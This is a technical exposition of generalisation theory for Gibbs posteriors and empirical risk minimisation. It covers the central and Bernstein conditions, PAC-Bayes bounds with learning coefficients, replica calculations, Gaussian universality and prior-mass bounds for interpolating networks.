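Catoni's section on relative bounds, published eight years earlier, contains the same condition in another form. He introduces these bounds because the minimum of r depends on the covariances between hypotheses, which his bounds on one risk at a time ignore. For 0–1 loss he writes the exponential moment of r(θ) − r(θ*) as a function of two numbers, the excess risk R(θ) − R_inf = p₊ − p₋ and the probability p₊ + p₋ that exactly one of the two hypotheses errs. From his formula, the moment at β = cn is at most 1 when

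R(θ) − R_inf ≥ tanh(c/2) × (p₊ + p₋).

A hypothesis may thus have nearly the same true risk as θ* only if it makes nearly the same errors.

For 0–1 loss p₊ + p₋ is also the second moment of the loss difference, which is the quantity in the Bernstein condition:

E (loss of θ − loss of θ*)² ≤ B × (R(θ) − R_inf)^(1/κ), with κ ≥ 1.

If κ = 1, this is the central condition with B = 1/tanh(c/2). For other bounded losses, van Erven and colleagues prove that the two conditions are equivalent up to constants. The margin assumption of Mammen and Tsybakov is the same inequality solved for the excess risk. Catoni's version for binary classification is R(θ) − R_inf ≥ g(p₊ + p₋)^κ for some constant g > 0.

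The exponent κ describes how noisy the labels are near the boundary between the classes. When every label has a 10% chance of being flipped, κ = 1 and g = 0.8. If instead the probability of a positive label rises linearly through 1/2 at the true threshold, labels close to the threshold are almost equally likely to be positive or negative. A threshold at distance x from the true one has excess risk proportional to x², and its errors differ from those of θ* with probability proportional to x, so κ = 2.

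For κ > 1 the central condition holds only with some slack ε:

E exp(−c(loss of θ − loss of θ*)) ≤ exp(cε).

The four-step proof still works and loses exactly ε, so the gap is at most ε + (log M)/(cn). The largest c that a slack of ε allows is proportional to ε^(1−1/κ). Choosing the best ε gives a gap of order

(log M/n)^(κ/(2κ−1)),

which is 1/n for κ = 1, n^(−2/3) for κ = 2 and close to 1/√n for large κ, up to powers of log M.

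Catoni obtains the same exponent for the excess true risk of the Gibbs posterior, with explicit constants, and notes that no estimator can improve on this exponent in the worst case. If κ = 1 and the class has dimension d in his sense (without a margin), the expected true risk at β = gn/2 is at most R_inf + 5.55d/(gn). For the thresholds with 10% flipped labels, d = 1 and β = 400, so the expected excess is at most 0.007.

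### The learning coefficient in place of the parameter count

In April 2026, Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, combined a condition of this type with the learning coefficient λ, the exponent that governs how much prior mass lies near the optimum. Write W for the loss difference between θ and θ* on one data point, and Δ for its expectation R(θ) − R_inf. They assume constants L and b such that, for every θ and every s between −1/(2b) and 1/(2b),

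E exp(s(W − Δ)) ≤ exp(s²LΔ/2).

The variance of W is then at most LΔ, so it vanishes as θ approaches the optimum. Setting s = −c gives the central condition for any c up to the smaller of 2/L and 1/(2b). The assumption also covers positive s, which the central condition does not.

Now let β = ωn with ω below both 2/L and 1/(2b), and let a = ωL/2. Their main theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

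π_β(R) − R_inf ≤ 2/((1 − a)β) × [−log(prior average of exp(−γΔ)) + log(2/δ)], where γ = (1 + a)β/2.

The proof uses a PAC-Bayes inequality twice. With negative s, it bounds the excess true risk of the Gibbs posterior by the excess empirical risk of any distribution ρ plus a multiple of KL(ρ, π). With positive s, it replaces the excess empirical risk of ρ by its excess true risk. The right side then depends on the data only through the choice of ρ, and the population Gibbs distribution at inverse temperature γ minimizes it. By the variational identity, the minimum is the population free energy in the theorem. For a fixed model and large n, the bracket is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a bounded term. The excess risk is therefore at most of order λ(log n)/n, whereas a parameter count would give (d/2)(log n)/n.

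This bounds the true risk of the posterior, not r_min. For the gap between the minima, one still has to control D.

Wang and Yang verify the assumption for squared loss when predictions lie between −B and B and the noise has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance σ². Then L = 32B² + 4σ². For B = σ = 1, L is 36 and β must stay below n/18, whereas a Bayesian who knows the noise variance would use n/2. The factor in front of the bracket is at least 144/n. With λ = 10, the leading term of the bound is 9.9 for n = 1,000, which is more than the largest possible excess squared error of 4, and falls to 0.020 for n = 1,000,000.

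They also treat logistic loss in a neighbourhood of the best predictor, provided the label probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. They call this requirement a margin condition, but Mammen and Tsybakov's margin condition keeps the probabilities away from 1/2.

Their first application is matrix completion. A learner sees noisy values of randomly chosen entries of a d₁ × d₂ matrix of rank r, and models it as a product of two factors with inner width H, larger than r. If d₁ ≥ d₂ + H − r, the learning coefficient is

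λ = (Hd₂ − Hr + d₁r)/2.

For matrices closer to square, a term of about (H − d₁ + d₂ − r)²/8 comes off. The second application is a ReLU network, whose units output the positive part of a weighted sum, trained on data that a smaller network of the same kind could have generated. Nagayasu and Watanabe had shown that λ is then at most half the number of parameters of the smaller network. These examples apply the formulas to particular sizes:

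| Model | Half the parameter count | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 20 matrix of rank 2, H = 10 | 5,100 | 1,090 |
| 100 × 100 matrix of rank 2, H = 10 | 1,000 | 582 |
| ReLU network with layers 10–1,000–1,000–1, truth 10–5–1 | 506,500 | at most 30.5 |

The reductions are large, but the bounded terms can outweigh them. For matrix completion, the theorem allows a term of order H²(d₁ + d₂) times a logarithm. In the first row of the table, H²(d₁ + d₂) is 102,000, while λ log n is 15,000 for a million observations. For the ReLU network, the remaining term does not depend on n, but the theorem does not limit how it grows with the size of the network. So λ describes how fast the bound eventually falls, but does not establish that the bound is small for a network with more weights than data points.

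### When β exceeds cn

At inverse temperatures above cn, E exp(−β(r(θ) − r(θ*))) can exceed 1 for some hypotheses, and it then grows exponentially with n. This growth may come from rare samples, in which case the typical posterior is unaffected. But if there are many such hypotheses with separate errors, some of them will have lower empirical risk than θ* on a typical sample, and a cold posterior will concentrate on them.

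*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) reports simulations in which this happens to Bayesian linear regression. Each data point depends on a fair coin toss. On heads, x is uniform between −1 and 1 and y is noise with variance σ₀². On tails, x and y are both 0. The best regression function is zero everywhere, and the simplest model contains it. The models are wrong only in assuming the same noise variance at every x.

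The Bayesian posterior overfitted badly on 100 data points with polynomials of degree up to 50. In the main experiments, which used independent input variables instead of powers of x, the posterior moved to increasingly complex models as the sample grew. The easy points at (0,0) caused the overfitting, and a posterior trained without them did well.

The failure occurs because the central condition does not hold at c = 1, the value that corresponds to standard Bayesian updating. The best single variance in the model is σ₀²/2, the average over heads and tails. A short calculation shows that, among regression functions combined with that variance, the condition holds up to c = 1/2 and fails beyond it. The noise on heads has twice the variance that the model assumes, so chance fits look more significant than they are. At c = 1, any non-zero polynomial through (0,0) has an expected likelihood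 ratio above 1 against the truth.

There is an equivalent way to see what goes wrong. Van Erven and colleagues show, for bounded losses or whenever a best hypothesis exists, that the central condition holds exactly when

R_inf ≤ E[−(1/c) log ρ(exp(−c × loss))] for every distribution ρ over hypotheses.

The right side is the quenched free energy for a single data point, with ρ as the prior. The central condition follows from choosing a ρ that puts weight 1 − t on θ* and t on θ. The right side then equals R_inf at t = 0. If it does not fall below R_inf for small t, its derivative at t = 0 must be nonnegative. That derivative is [1 − E exp(−c(loss of θ − loss of θ*))]/c, so the expectation is at most 1, which is the central condition.

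For log loss and c = 1, the inequality means that no mixture of the model's distributions predicts better than the best single one. In the regression example, mixtures predict better, which Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression. The posterior mixture then predicts well under log loss, but the regression functions it contains predict poorly under squared loss. They write that further study is needed to determine whether real data produce the same effect.

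For classification, the worst case is known exactly. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, study the distribution ρ that minimises

n × H(ρ(r)) + T × KL(ρ, π),

where H is the binary entropy and T sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is a Gibbs posterior with β = (n/T) log((1 − q)/q), where q is its own mean empirical risk. For T = 1 and q = 0.1 this is 2.2n, the value of cn for labels with 10% random flips. So T = 1 is the Bayesian choice for a learner who believes in random flips and estimates their rate from the data.

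If the flips are not random in this way, T = 1 can fail however large the sample. Suppose a hypothesis with true risk 0.2 has a fixed share of the prior. Their formula gives these worst-case limits for the true risk of the posterior:

| T | Worst-case true risk as n → ∞ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.22 |
| growing with n, but more slowly than n/log n | 0.20 |

The worst case combines one good hypothesis with infinitely many worse ones whose errors are independent. For T = 1, the worse ones have true risk just under 0.39, which makes c about 0.95. By contrast, a posterior with mean empirical risk of 0.2 or less has β of at least 1.39n. The same lower limits apply to a full Bayesian posterior with a fixed prior on the flip rate. It is an open question whether raising T also fixes the problem for that posterior.

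### Choosing β without knowing c

The constant c depends on the unknown distribution of the data. For 0–1 loss one could try to estimate it by replacing θ* with the empirical risk minimiser θ̂ and probabilities with sample frequencies. Catoni does something close to this. For a number x, his empirical margin function is the largest value over θ of

(fraction of sample points on which exactly one of θ and θ̂ errs) − x[r(θ) − r(θ̂)].

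If θ̂ makes no errors, this function is zero at x = 1, because every such point is then an error of θ. If some other hypothesis makes as many errors as θ̂ but on different points, the function is positive for every x. Catoni does not determine how close the function is to its population counterpart, and he uses a different construction for estimators that provably adapt to the margin.

Grünwald and van Ommen instead choose β/n by how well the resulting posterior predicts. Their SafeBayes method tries a grid of values from 1 downwards. For each value and each i, it computes the posterior from the first i − 1 data points, then the average loss on point i of hypotheses drawn from that posterior. It picks the value with the smallest total loss over the sample.

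SafeBayes must average the loss over the posterior. A Bayesian would instead average the predicted probabilities and then take the logarithm, which rewards hypercompression and tends to select a temperature near 1. In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose about 0.4 and predicted well. It clearly outperformed standard Bayes across the experiments with wrong models and did hardly worse with correct ones. It requires a new posterior for every data point and every grid value, and the temperature it selects is useful but does not estimate c.

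A learner can also give up the 1/n rate and use a temperature that is safe for every c. In the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, the best T is about √(n/(K + log n)), where K is the relative entropy of a good competing distribution to the prior. Up to logarithms, β then grows like √n and the excess risk shrinks like 1/√n. The value of β that balances the general bound for M hypotheses, √(8n log M), also grows like √n.

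## Exact minima when parameters grow in proportion to data

A gap of dσ²/n vanishes as the sample size n grows if the number of parameters d stays fixed, but it tends to a positive constant if d grows in proportion to n. General bounds rarely estimate that constant accurately, but in several models one can calculate both minima exactly.

### Linear regression

Suppose each data point consists of a vector x of d independent standard normal inputs and a label y = x·θ* + noise, where the noise is independent of x and has mean 0 and variance σ². Under squared loss, a coefficient vector θ has true risk R(θ) = σ² + |θ − θ*|², so R_inf = σ².

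X is the n × d matrix of inputs, y is the vector of labels and ε is the vector of noise terms, with n > d + 1.

1. As θ varies, Xθ moves through a d-dimensional subspace of n-dimensional space. Least squares picks the point of this subspace that is closest to y.
2. Since Xθ* lies in the subspace, the residual is the part of ε perpendicular to it.
3. There are n − d perpendicular directions, and each adds σ² to the expected squared length of the residual. Dividing by n gives E r_min = σ²(1 − d/n).
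4. The rest of ε shifts the coefficients by θ̂ − θ* = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε. The expected squared length of this shift is σ² times the expected trace of (XᵀX)⁻¹, which is d/(n − d − 1) for normal inputs. So E R(θ̂) = σ²(1 + d/(n − d − 1)).

For n = 100, d = 20 and σ² = 1, the minimum empirical risk averages 0.80, the infimum of true risk is 1.00, and the fitted rule has an expected true risk of 1.25. The gap between the minima is therefore 0.20 and the regret is 0.25. The gap and the regret were equal in mean estimation, and they would be equal here too if new labels came with the same 100 input vectors. The extra 0.05 comes from new inputs that point in directions the sample covered poorly.

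With normal noise, r_min has a standard deviation of 0.13 at this size. For n = 10,000 and d = 2,000, the standard deviation falls to 0.013, while the gap is still 0.20. As d approaches n, the regret becomes much larger than the gap. With d = 90 and n = 100, the gap is 0.90 and the regret is 10.

Only step 4 assumes that the inputs are normally distributed. The first three steps work for any inputs that give X rank d, so for those inputs r_min/(1 − d/n) is an unbiased estimate of σ².

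### The free energy in closed form

Let the prior make the coefficients independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance τ². The exponent −βr(θ) − |θ|²/(2τ²) is quadratic in θ, so Z is a Gaussian integral. If s₁, …, s_d are the eigenvalues of XᵀX/n, the result is

F_β = min over θ of [r(θ) + |θ|²/(2βτ²)] + (1/(2β)) × (sum over j of log(1 + 2βτ²s_j)).

The first term is the minimum of the ridge regression objective, which penalises large coefficients. As β → ∞, the penalty disappears and this term tends to r_min. The second term shrinks like (d/2)(log β)/β, the rate Laplace's method gives for a quadratic minimum.

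In the table, n = 100, d = 20, σ² = 1 and τ² = 1/20, and θ* is also drawn from the prior. The eigenvalue distribution is approximated by its limit for large matrices, which is accurate enough here.

| β | Quenched free energy | Population free energy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.34 | 1.53 |
| 500 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 5,000 | 0.81 | 1.01 |
| ∞ | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A Bayesian who knows the noise variance would use β = n/2 = 50. At that β, both free energies are still far above R_inf. By the time the population free energy gets close to R_inf, β is many times n and the quenched free energy is already well below R_inf. So Catoni's condition, β large and β/n small, doesn't help when the number of parameters is proportional to n. That many parameters can't settle near their best values while β is much smaller than n, although a few can.

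### From free energy to minimum in other models

Most models have no such formula for a single sample. The general method is to set β = an for a constant a, calculate the limit of the quenched free energy as n and d grow at a fixed ratio, and only then let a → ∞.

The low-temperature inequality justifies this order of limits. In these models, the prior mass of hypotheses within η of the minimum typically shrinks exponentially in n, so D = E log[1/V_r(η)] is at most Cn for some C that depends on η. Hence

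E r_min ≤ E F_β ≤ E r_min + η + C/a,

and the error bound doesn't grow with n. The hard part is the average of log Z. Physicists usually calculate it with the replica method:

1. For small k, Zᵏ is about 1 + k log Z. So E log Z is the limit of (1/k) log E Zᵏ as k → 0.
2. Let k be a positive whole number at first. Then Zᵏ is the partition function of k hypotheses, called replicas, that share one sample. Because the data points are independent, E Zᵏ is the prior average of the n-th power of a one-point expectation, that of exp(−a × the sum of the k losses).
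3. If the inputs are normal, the k outputs x·θ₁, …, x·θ_k are jointly normal. The one-point expectation therefore depends on the replicas only through their overlaps, the products θᵢ·θⱼ, and through their overlaps with θ* if the labels depend on it.
4. This turns an average over kd coordinates into an average over a small table of overlaps, weighted by the prior mass of the replicas that have those overlaps. Everything is exponential in n, so Laplace's method selects a single table.
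5. Searching all tables is impractical, so one guesses the form of the best one. The simplest guess, replica symmetry, gives every pair of replicas the same overlap. The result is a formula in which k need not be a whole number, and one lets k → 0.
6. As a → ∞, replicas that share a single minimum come together. Their overlap approaches the squared length of one hypothesis, with a difference of order 1/a. What remains is an optimisation over a few numbers, and its value is the minimum empirical risk.

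*Generalization properties of the token perceptron* (Bocchi, Negri and colleagues, 2026) applies these steps to a simplified model of token prediction. A linear predictor reads a long sequence of tokens, each a vector with m components, and applies a separate m × m matrix at each position. A "teacher" of the same form supplies the labels. The free energy depends on the overlap between two trained predictors, or "students", and the overlap between student and teacher. One term measures the volume of students with those overlaps, and the other measures their training loss. Setting the derivatives with respect to the two overlaps to zero gives the equilibrium at each temperature. At β → ∞, the solution describes the students that minimise the training loss, and their overlap with the teacher determines their error on new sequences.

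In one version of the model, the label is the direction of the teacher's output. A student can copy the teacher exactly, so the lowest achievable error is zero both on the sample and on new data. The calculation is therefore useful for finding the true risk of the fitted student. For m > 1, a suitable loss brings that risk to zero above m²/(m − 1) examples per position. This threshold is the number of unknown weights per position, m², divided by the number of equations each example supplies, m − 1. For m = 2, it is four examples per position.

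### How far one can trust the method

Bocchi and colleagues call the replica method non-rigorous. One reason is that the values of E Zᵏ at whole numbers k do not in general determine the values in between. Another is that the calculation lets n grow before k → 0, although the identity in step 1 requires the opposite order. In the random energy model, whole-number moments can also reflect rare, favorable samples, while the limit k → 0 reflects typical ones, so the extrapolation has to get from one to the other. Still, Aubin (2020), in *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning*, describes such statistical-physics techniques as "believed to lead to the correct result in many situations", and proofs by other routes have confirmed many replica formulas.

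The most common mistake is a wrong guess in step 5. If the sample has many separate near-minima, two replicas may be near the same one or different ones, so the overlap varies between pairs. Replica symmetry breaking allows for this by sorting the replicas into groups with a higher overlap inside each group, and if necessary into groups of groups. Michel Talagrand proved in 2006 that Giorgio Parisi's full version of this scheme gives the correct free energy for a standard class of spin glasses.

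For convex losses and normal inputs, mathematicians have derived the same formulas without the replica method. *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions* (Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues, 2025) extends this to non-convex losses by bounding the minimum from below and above. The lower bound comes from a theorem of Gordon's, which compares a minimisation involving a random matrix with a simpler one involving two random vectors. For the upper bound, the paper constructs an approximate message passing algorithm, whose progress can be tracked exactly with a few numbers, and shows that it reaches the lower bound.

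The two bounds meet if the algorithm is stable at the solution. This is the replicon condition, which physicists had already proposed as the limit of replica symmetry. One can check it from the solution of the low-dimensional problem, and if it fails, the replica-symmetric formula is known to be wrong. A non-convex loss can satisfy the condition. Vilucchio and colleagues use their theorem to show that, for data with outliers, the non-convex Tukey loss can beat the more common Huber loss. They also assume that a fitted output changes continuously with the data. The 0–1 loss violates this assumption, because the fit either corrects a misclassified point completely or does not correct it at all.

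### Random labels and Rademacher complexity

With coin-flip labels, where every classifier has true risk 1/2, the minimum empirical risk shows how well a class can fit pure noise. Statisticians measure this ability by the Rademacher complexity. For classifiers with outputs f(x) = ±1 and independent coin flips ε₁, …, ε_n, also ±1, it is

Rad = E [largest value over the class of (1/n) × (sum of εᵢ f(xᵢ))].

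With the coin flips as labels, a classifier with empirical risk r has an average εᵢ f(xᵢ) of 1 − 2r. So

Rad = 1 − 2 E r_min = 2 (R_inf − E r_min).

Abbara, Aubin and colleagues pointed out this identity in *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses* (2019). It makes the Rademacher complexity a ground-state energy, up to a change of scale. For the threshold classifiers on 1,000 points, the gap with coin-flip labels was 0.025, so the classifiers' Rademacher complexity is 0.05.

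The complexity Rad also limits the gap between the minima for real labels. A standard theorem says that, however the labels arise, the expected value of the largest difference R(θ) − r(θ) in the class is at most Rad. Since R_inf − r_min is no larger than R(θ̂) − r(θ̂), the expected gap is also at most Rad, and therefore at most twice the expected gap for coin-flip labels.

Abbara and colleagues studied the perceptron, which outputs the sign of θ·x. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that, for normal inputs in d dimensions, a perceptron can typically fit random labels without error as long as n < 2d. In the limit of large d, r_min = 0 and Rad = 1 up to n = 2d. Beyond that, Abbara and colleagues prove that Rad falls like √(d/n). The upper bound follows from the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which is d. For the lower bound they use Hebb's rule, which sets θ to the sum of the input vectors, each multiplied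 by its label. At n = 10d, this rule reduces the error on random labels to 0.376.

The replica method should give the exact value. Under replica symmetry, their zero-temperature formula reduces to

r_min = Pr(N > κ), where the integral of t²φ(t) from 0 to κ equals d/n.

Here N is a standard normal variable and φ is its density. In effect, the perceptron corrects every data point that would otherwise lie on the wrong side of the boundary by less than κ, and leaves those farther on the wrong side misclassified. The condition on κ limits the total squared correction to d. At n = 2d, κ is infinite and there are no errors. At n = 10d, κ is 1.00 and r_min is 0.158.

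This formula cannot be right for large samples. At n = 1,000d it gives r_min = 0.422. But by Cover's count, a perceptron can produce only about exp(0.0079n) different labellings of given inputs. The finite-class bound √(log M/(2n)) then limits the gap to 0.063, so E r_min is at least 0.437. Abbara and colleagues noticed the conflict in the rates, since the replica-symmetric Rademacher complexity falls only like (d/n)^(1/3). One step of replica symmetry breaking restores the square-root rate, and a second step hardly changes the curve. They leave the exact constant as an open question for physicists.

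If every weight must be +1 or −1, physicists predict that the perceptron can fit random labels up to about n = 0.83d. Abbara and colleagues find its minimum error above this capacity from the temperature at which the entropy reaches zero, just as freezing determines the minimum in the random energy model. They also compare the Rademacher bound with the error of a student that learns from a teacher perceptron, for both spherical and binary weights, and the bound is far too pessimistic. In a two-layer network with K hidden units, the student's error falls like Kd/n once n is much larger than Kd. The capacity for random labels grows faster, like K√(log K) × d, so for large K the network learns the rule well over a range of sample sizes where Rad is still 1.

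These calculations assume normally distributed inputs, which images are not. Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2022), in *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels*, tested whether this matters. They passed images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 through fixed feature maps, replaced the labels with coin flips and minimised either the squared loss or the hinge loss, a convex substitute for the number of errors. As n/d varied, the minimum training loss was indistinguishable from the curve for normal inputs.

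With labels ±1 and almost no regularisation, their squared-loss curve is ½(1 − d/n) for n > d. Apart from the factor ½, which comes from their definition of the loss, this is the regression formula with σ² = 1, and the projection argument gives it for any full-rank inputs. The agreement for the hinge loss is more surprising. Gerace and colleagues prove it for mixtures of normal distributions whose components satisfy a homogeneity condition, and the proof covers every convex loss.

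### When only the first two moments matter

A more general result explains much of this agreement. Saeed and Montanari (2026), in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, first presented in 2022 and revised in June 2026, compare two learning problems that differ only in the distribution of the inputs. In one the inputs x have some arbitrary distribution, and in the other they are normal with the same mean and covariance. The theorem says that the minimum empirical risks have the same limit as n and d grow in proportion. The loss need not be convex. The main conditions are:

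- The data points are independent, and the inputs have tails no heavier than normal ones.
- The loss depends on the inputs through a fixed number of projections θ·x and varies continuously with them.
- For every allowed θ, the projection θ·x on a new data point is approximately normal, with an error that vanishes uniformly over the class.

In earlier proofs for dependent inputs, Hu and Lu replaced the data points with normal ones one at a time and bounded how far the minimiser moved. They needed strong convexity, because without it a small change in the data can move the minimiser to a distant part of the class. Saeed and Montanari avoid tracking the minimiser by working with the free energy.

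1. They replace the class by a finite net, a set of hypotheses such that every member of the class lies within a small distance of one of them. The net has at most exp(Cn) members, where C depends on the spacing.
2. For β = an, the free energy of the net differs from its minimum by at most C/a. This is the bound (log M)/β for a finite class.
3. They rotate the inputs gradually from one distribution to the other, using sin(t)x + cos(t)g for centred inputs, where g is the normal counterpart of x and t runs from 0 to π/2. The free energy is smooth in t, so it suffices to show that its derivative vanishes as n grows.
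4. The derivative contains a Gibbs average in a denominator. A polynomial approximation of 1/z removes it, with a degree that does not depend on n. Only a bounded number of projections of each data point then remain, and these are approximately jointly normal. For exactly normal inputs the rotated vector and its derivative are independent, so the expected change is zero.
5. Finally they let n → ∞, then a → ∞, and then shrink the spacing of the net.

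The third condition also makes R(θ) nearly the same for both input distributions, uniformly over the class. R_inf and the gap between the minima are therefore also the same for both in the limit. This agreement between the two distributions holds even when the training error r and the test error R are far apart.

Two counterexamples show why the condition on projections matters. In the first, each input vector has a single non-zero entry, ±√d in a random position, and every entry of θ is ±1/√d. The loss |θ·x| is then always 1, so every hypothesis has empirical risk 1. With normal inputs of the same mean and covariance, the minimum empirical risk is at most 0.80.

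Suppose the inputs have independent entries ±1, θ has length 1, and the loss is zero only at θ·x = ±1. Then any θ with all its weight on one coordinate has zero loss. If the inputs are normal instead, the minimum empirical risk stays above a positive constant once n/d is large enough. For inputs with independent entries, the condition on projections holds if no single coordinate makes up a noticeable share of θ.

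Checking that the minimiser spreads its weight in this way takes extra work, which Saeed and Montanari do for several cases, including many models with more parameters than data points. Their applications include random features, where only the last layer of a two-layer network learns, and neural tangent features, which replace the network with a linear approximation around its initial weights. In simulations with 200 data points and a non-convex loss, training and test errors closely matched those for normal inputs. The theorem does not cover networks that learn their own features, because their inner weights depend on the sample.

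Results about the true risk R(θ̂) of the fitted rule need stronger assumptions than results about r_min. As *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) notes, a small change in the training data may move the minimiser a long way while leaving the training error nearly the same. One remedy is to add s times the true risk to the empirical risk. If the minimum of this sum has a limit that is differentiable in s at s = 0, the derivative there is the true risk of the minimiser, and universality of the minimum extends to that risk.

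Researchers have since applied these techniques to maximum-margin classifiers, regression with missing entries and fitting ellipsoids through random points. Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, study what happens when the condition on projections fails. They regard this condition as a significant limitation because a fitted rule may align with directions in which the data are not Gaussian, such as the direction that separates two clusters.

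In their example, the inputs have independent entries with two-peaked distributions, and the loss is a weighted mixture of squared and absolute error. With squared error alone, assuming normal inputs gives the correct test error even though the fitted rule's outputs are not normal. Once absolute error has a positive weight, the same assumption gives the wrong test error. They propose instead modeling the output on a new data point as the sum of two parts. The first is the input's projection on the average fitted rule, and it keeps its non-normal shape. The second is independent normal noise. This model matches their simulations, but its derivation relies on a version of Gordon's comparison for non-normal inputs that they conjecture but do not prove.

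## Temperatures so low that the model fits any labels

Nobody has an exact formula for the minimum empirical risk r_min or the infimum of true risk R_inf in a large network that learns its own features, but r_min is easy to guess. A network with many more weights than data points can usually fit its sample almost perfectly, even when coin flips replace the labels, so r_min is usually close to zero whatever the labels are. R_inf is 1/2 for coin-flip labels and may be close to zero for real ones. We therefore can't infer R_inf from r_min in this interpolation regime.

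The inequality E r_min ≤ R_inf still holds, but it implies only that R_inf is not negative. Any further information about R_inf has to come from an upper bound. R_inf is at most the true risk of any typical draw from the Gibbs posterior, so an upper bound on that draw's true risk also bounds R_inf. It is difficult to find a bound that stays below 1/2 at temperatures low enough for a good fit.

### Why bounds in β/n fail above β = n

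Suppose again that the class can produce every labelling of the sample, with equal prior mass on each, and that coin flips decide the labels. The mean empirical risk under the Gibbs posterior is then 1/(1 + exp(β/n)), which is 0.27 at β = n, 0.12 at β = 2n and 0.0003 at β = 8n. The true risk is 1/2 at every β. A bound on the difference between true and empirical risk that depends only on β and n must hold in this case too, so at β = 8n it must allow a difference of almost 1/2, even for data where the actual difference is tiny.

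The known bounds of this kind become useless sooner than that. The bound β/(2n), derived earlier from mutual information, reaches 1/2 at β = n. Maurer gives a version for a single hypothesis θ̂ drawn from the Gibbs posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ,

kl(r(θ̂), R(θ̂)) ≤ [β + log(2√n/δ)]/n.

For n = 8,000, δ = 0.01 and zero training error, this bound limits the true risk to 0.096 at β = 800, 0.50 at β ≈ 5,500 and 0.9997 at β = 64,000. But Maurer cites experiments by Dziugaite and Roy in which networks trained on real labels still generalised at β well above n, and a bound that explains this has to depend on the data.

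### The prior mass of good fits

Maurer's 2025 paper replaces β by a quantity that depends on the sample. Let μ(t) be the prior mass of the hypotheses with empirical risk at most t. His bound says that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the draw, for every s,

kl(r(θ̂), R(θ̂)) ≤ [βs + log(1/μ(r(θ̂) + s)) + log(2√n/δ)]/n.

The proof takes three steps, and the first two use inequalities that have appeared before.

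1. The PAC-Bayes inequality for a single draw has log(dπ_β/dπ)(θ̂) in place of the first two terms. For the Gibbs posterior this is −βr(θ̂) − log Z.
2. Drop from Z every hypothesis with empirical risk above r(θ̂) + s. What remains gives Z ≥ exp(−β(r(θ̂) + s)) μ(r(θ̂) + s), as in the proof of the low-temperature inequality.
3. Substituting this cancels r(θ̂) and leaves βs + log(1/μ(r(θ̂) + s)).

With s = 1, all hypotheses are included, so μ = 1 and we recover the bound in β/n. With s = 0, β drops out of the bound, and the penalty is at most log(1/p), where p is the prior mass of the minimisers, provided p > 0. Maurer shows that the best penalty over s tends to this value as β → ∞, so the bound stays finite at zero temperature. In a finite class of M equally weighted hypotheses, K of which tie for the lowest empirical risk, the limiting penalty is log(M/K).

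Under 0–1 loss, the minimisers always have positive mass. For a network with a bias after its last layer, Maurer proves that if some setting of the weights classifies every training point correctly with a positive margin, so does every setting in an open set around it. The minimisers usually have no mass under squared or log loss. The penalty then grows with β, but only like λ log β, because μ(r_min + η) ≈ cη^λ.

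Maurer uses this bound to estimate that, for the MNIST images of handwritten digits, the prior mass on networks with training error below 0.001 is about e^(−100), or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The estimate assumes 10,000 training examples, a test error of 1%, β = 100,000 and s of about 0.001. These figures are orders of magnitude, and putting them back into the bound gives about 2% instead of 1%, because βs adds another 100 to the penalty.

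The mass for coin-flip labels is far smaller than 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Any fixed network fits n coin flips with probability 2^(−n), so the mass of perfect fits averages exactly 2^(−n) over samples, whatever the architecture and the prior. For 10,000 images in two classes this is 10^(−3010), and allowing ten errors raises it only to 10^(−2977). The mass for real labels can therefore be thousands of orders of magnitude below Maurer's figure even if real labels are much easier to fit than random ones.

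Drawing networks from the prior cannot confirm such a mass, since at a billion draws per second the first success would take about 10²⁷ years. If N draws produce no success, the mass is probably below about 3/N, but the bound needs a lower limit on the mass. Maurer concedes that his bound seems incomputable even though it depends only on the training data.

### Measuring the mass through training errors

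A year later Maurer and colleagues got around this by not counting at all. The integral over temperature expresses −log Z as the area under the curve of mean empirical risk against inverse temperature, so the penalty for a draw θ̂ is

log(dπ_β/dπ)(θ̂) = (area from 0 to β) − βr(θ̂).

If θ̂ makes no training errors, only the area is left. Each height on the curve is the average training error at a given temperature, which one can estimate by sampling at that temperature.

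Suppose a fraction e^(−100) of the prior has empirical risk 0 and the rest has 0.5. The curve stays at 0.5 until β = 200, where the two parts have equal weight, and then drops to zero. The area under it is 0.5 × 200 = 100, the logarithm of one over the fraction. With n = 8,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound on the true risk is 0.014, however large β becomes. For the class that produces all labellings, the area rises to n log 2 ≈ 5,545 as β → ∞, and the bound is 0.5006, almost exactly the true risk of 0.5. Both examples have a training error near zero at low temperature, but the error falls at a higher temperature in the first. Maurer and colleagues argue that low training errors at high temperature signal good generalisation at low temperature.

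(The first of these two classes would defeat any practical sampler, which would never find the good fraction. A sampler can follow the curve only if the training error falls gradually. If the sampler misses good hypotheses, it overestimates the area and the bound becomes weaker, not false.)

In their main experiments, Maurer and colleagues trained networks on either 8,000 MNIST examples, to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, or 8,000 CIFAR-10 examples, to tell animals from vehicles. They trained each network with the true labels and again with random ones, using gradient descent with added noise, at β = 0, 500, 1,000 and so on, doubling up to 64,000, which is eight times n. To estimate the area under the curve, they multiplied the mean training loss at each β by the distance to the next β and added up the products. Since the curve never rises, this sum cannot fall below the area if the mean losses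 are right.

On MNIST with true labels, the training error of a network with two hidden layers fell from 0.5 to 0.17 at β = 500 and to 0.1 at β = 1,000. If these were the losses in the sum, the area under the curve up to β = 2,000 would be at most 435, compared with 1,000 if the loss stayed at 0.5. With random labels, the training error also fell to about 0.1 or less at β = 64,000, but the bound stayed above 0.5, as it should.

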